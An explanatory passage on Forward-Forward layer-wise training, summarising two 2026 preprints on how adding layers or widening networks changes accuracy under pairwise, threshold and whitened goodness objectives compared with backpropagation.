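When a network trains by backpropagation, adding a layer changes what all the others learn. Forward-Forward training avoids this because each layer has its own objective and receives no signal from the layers above. The first three layers therefore learn the same thing whether the network has three layers or seven. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real images and weakly to distorted ones. The strength of the response, called goodness, is the sum of the squared activations.

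The preprint *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (Giannitrapani and Frezza, 2026) uses this property to isolate the effect of added layers. It compares small convolutional networks with three, five and seven layers, trained on 300 images per class with 13 random seeds. A linear classifier takes features from all layers as input. As a check, Giannitrapani and Frezza also applied a classifier to the first three layers alone, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points across the three depths.

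They tried three objectives. The pairwise objective requires only that real images have higher goodness than distorted ones, which a layer can achieve more easily by making its weights larger. The threshold objective requires goodness above a fixed value on real images and below it on distorted ones. The whitened objective measures goodness relative to the layer's usual responses to distorted images, so larger weights don't help. The table shows how much the added layers changed accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

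| Objective | Two added layers | Four added layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | −3.66 points | −7.14 points |
| Threshold | −6.17 points | −9.12 points |
| Whitened | −0.51 points | −1.46 points |

Adding four layers lowered performance on CIFAR-10 by 1.55 points under the pairwise objective. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised performance by about 6 to 9 points under every objective. The effect of the extra layers therefore depends on the task, even though the layers below them are unchanged.

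Growing weights don't explain the harm from added layers. Goodness on Imagenette typically rose 133-fold in the fastest-growing layer under the pairwise objective and only 1.4-fold under the threshold objective, yet added layers did more harm under the threshold objective. Giannitrapani and Frezza tested two other explanations and rejected both. The classifier may be a factor. It could ignore the added layers and lose nothing, but with only 3,000 training images, extra features give it more chances to overfit.

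The task may matter more than the training method in some of these cases. When Giannitrapani and Frezza trained the same networks with backpropagation, going from three layers to seven lowered accuracy from 52.69% to 51.34% on Imagenette and from 44.63% to 42.85% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped by about as much with the whitened objective on Imagenette and the pairwise objective on CIFAR-10. Only the much larger drops on Imagenette with the pairwise and threshold objectives point clearly to a problem with the training method.

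The best balance of width and depth may also depend on the training method. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, either end to end with backpropagation or one layer at a time. Making an eight-layer network 16 times as wide raised its final accuracy by 12.01 points with layer-by-layer training, but by only 0.07 points with backpropagation. Narrowing a network to fit more layers into the same budget could therefore reduce accuracy much more with layer-by-layer training.

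The small gain under backpropagation depends partly on when accuracy is measured, because the wide networks became less accurate late in training. At its peak, the widest eight-layer network was still more accurate with backpropagation than with layer-by-layer training. A comparison of depths can also depend on when accuracy is measured if one network peaks before the other.
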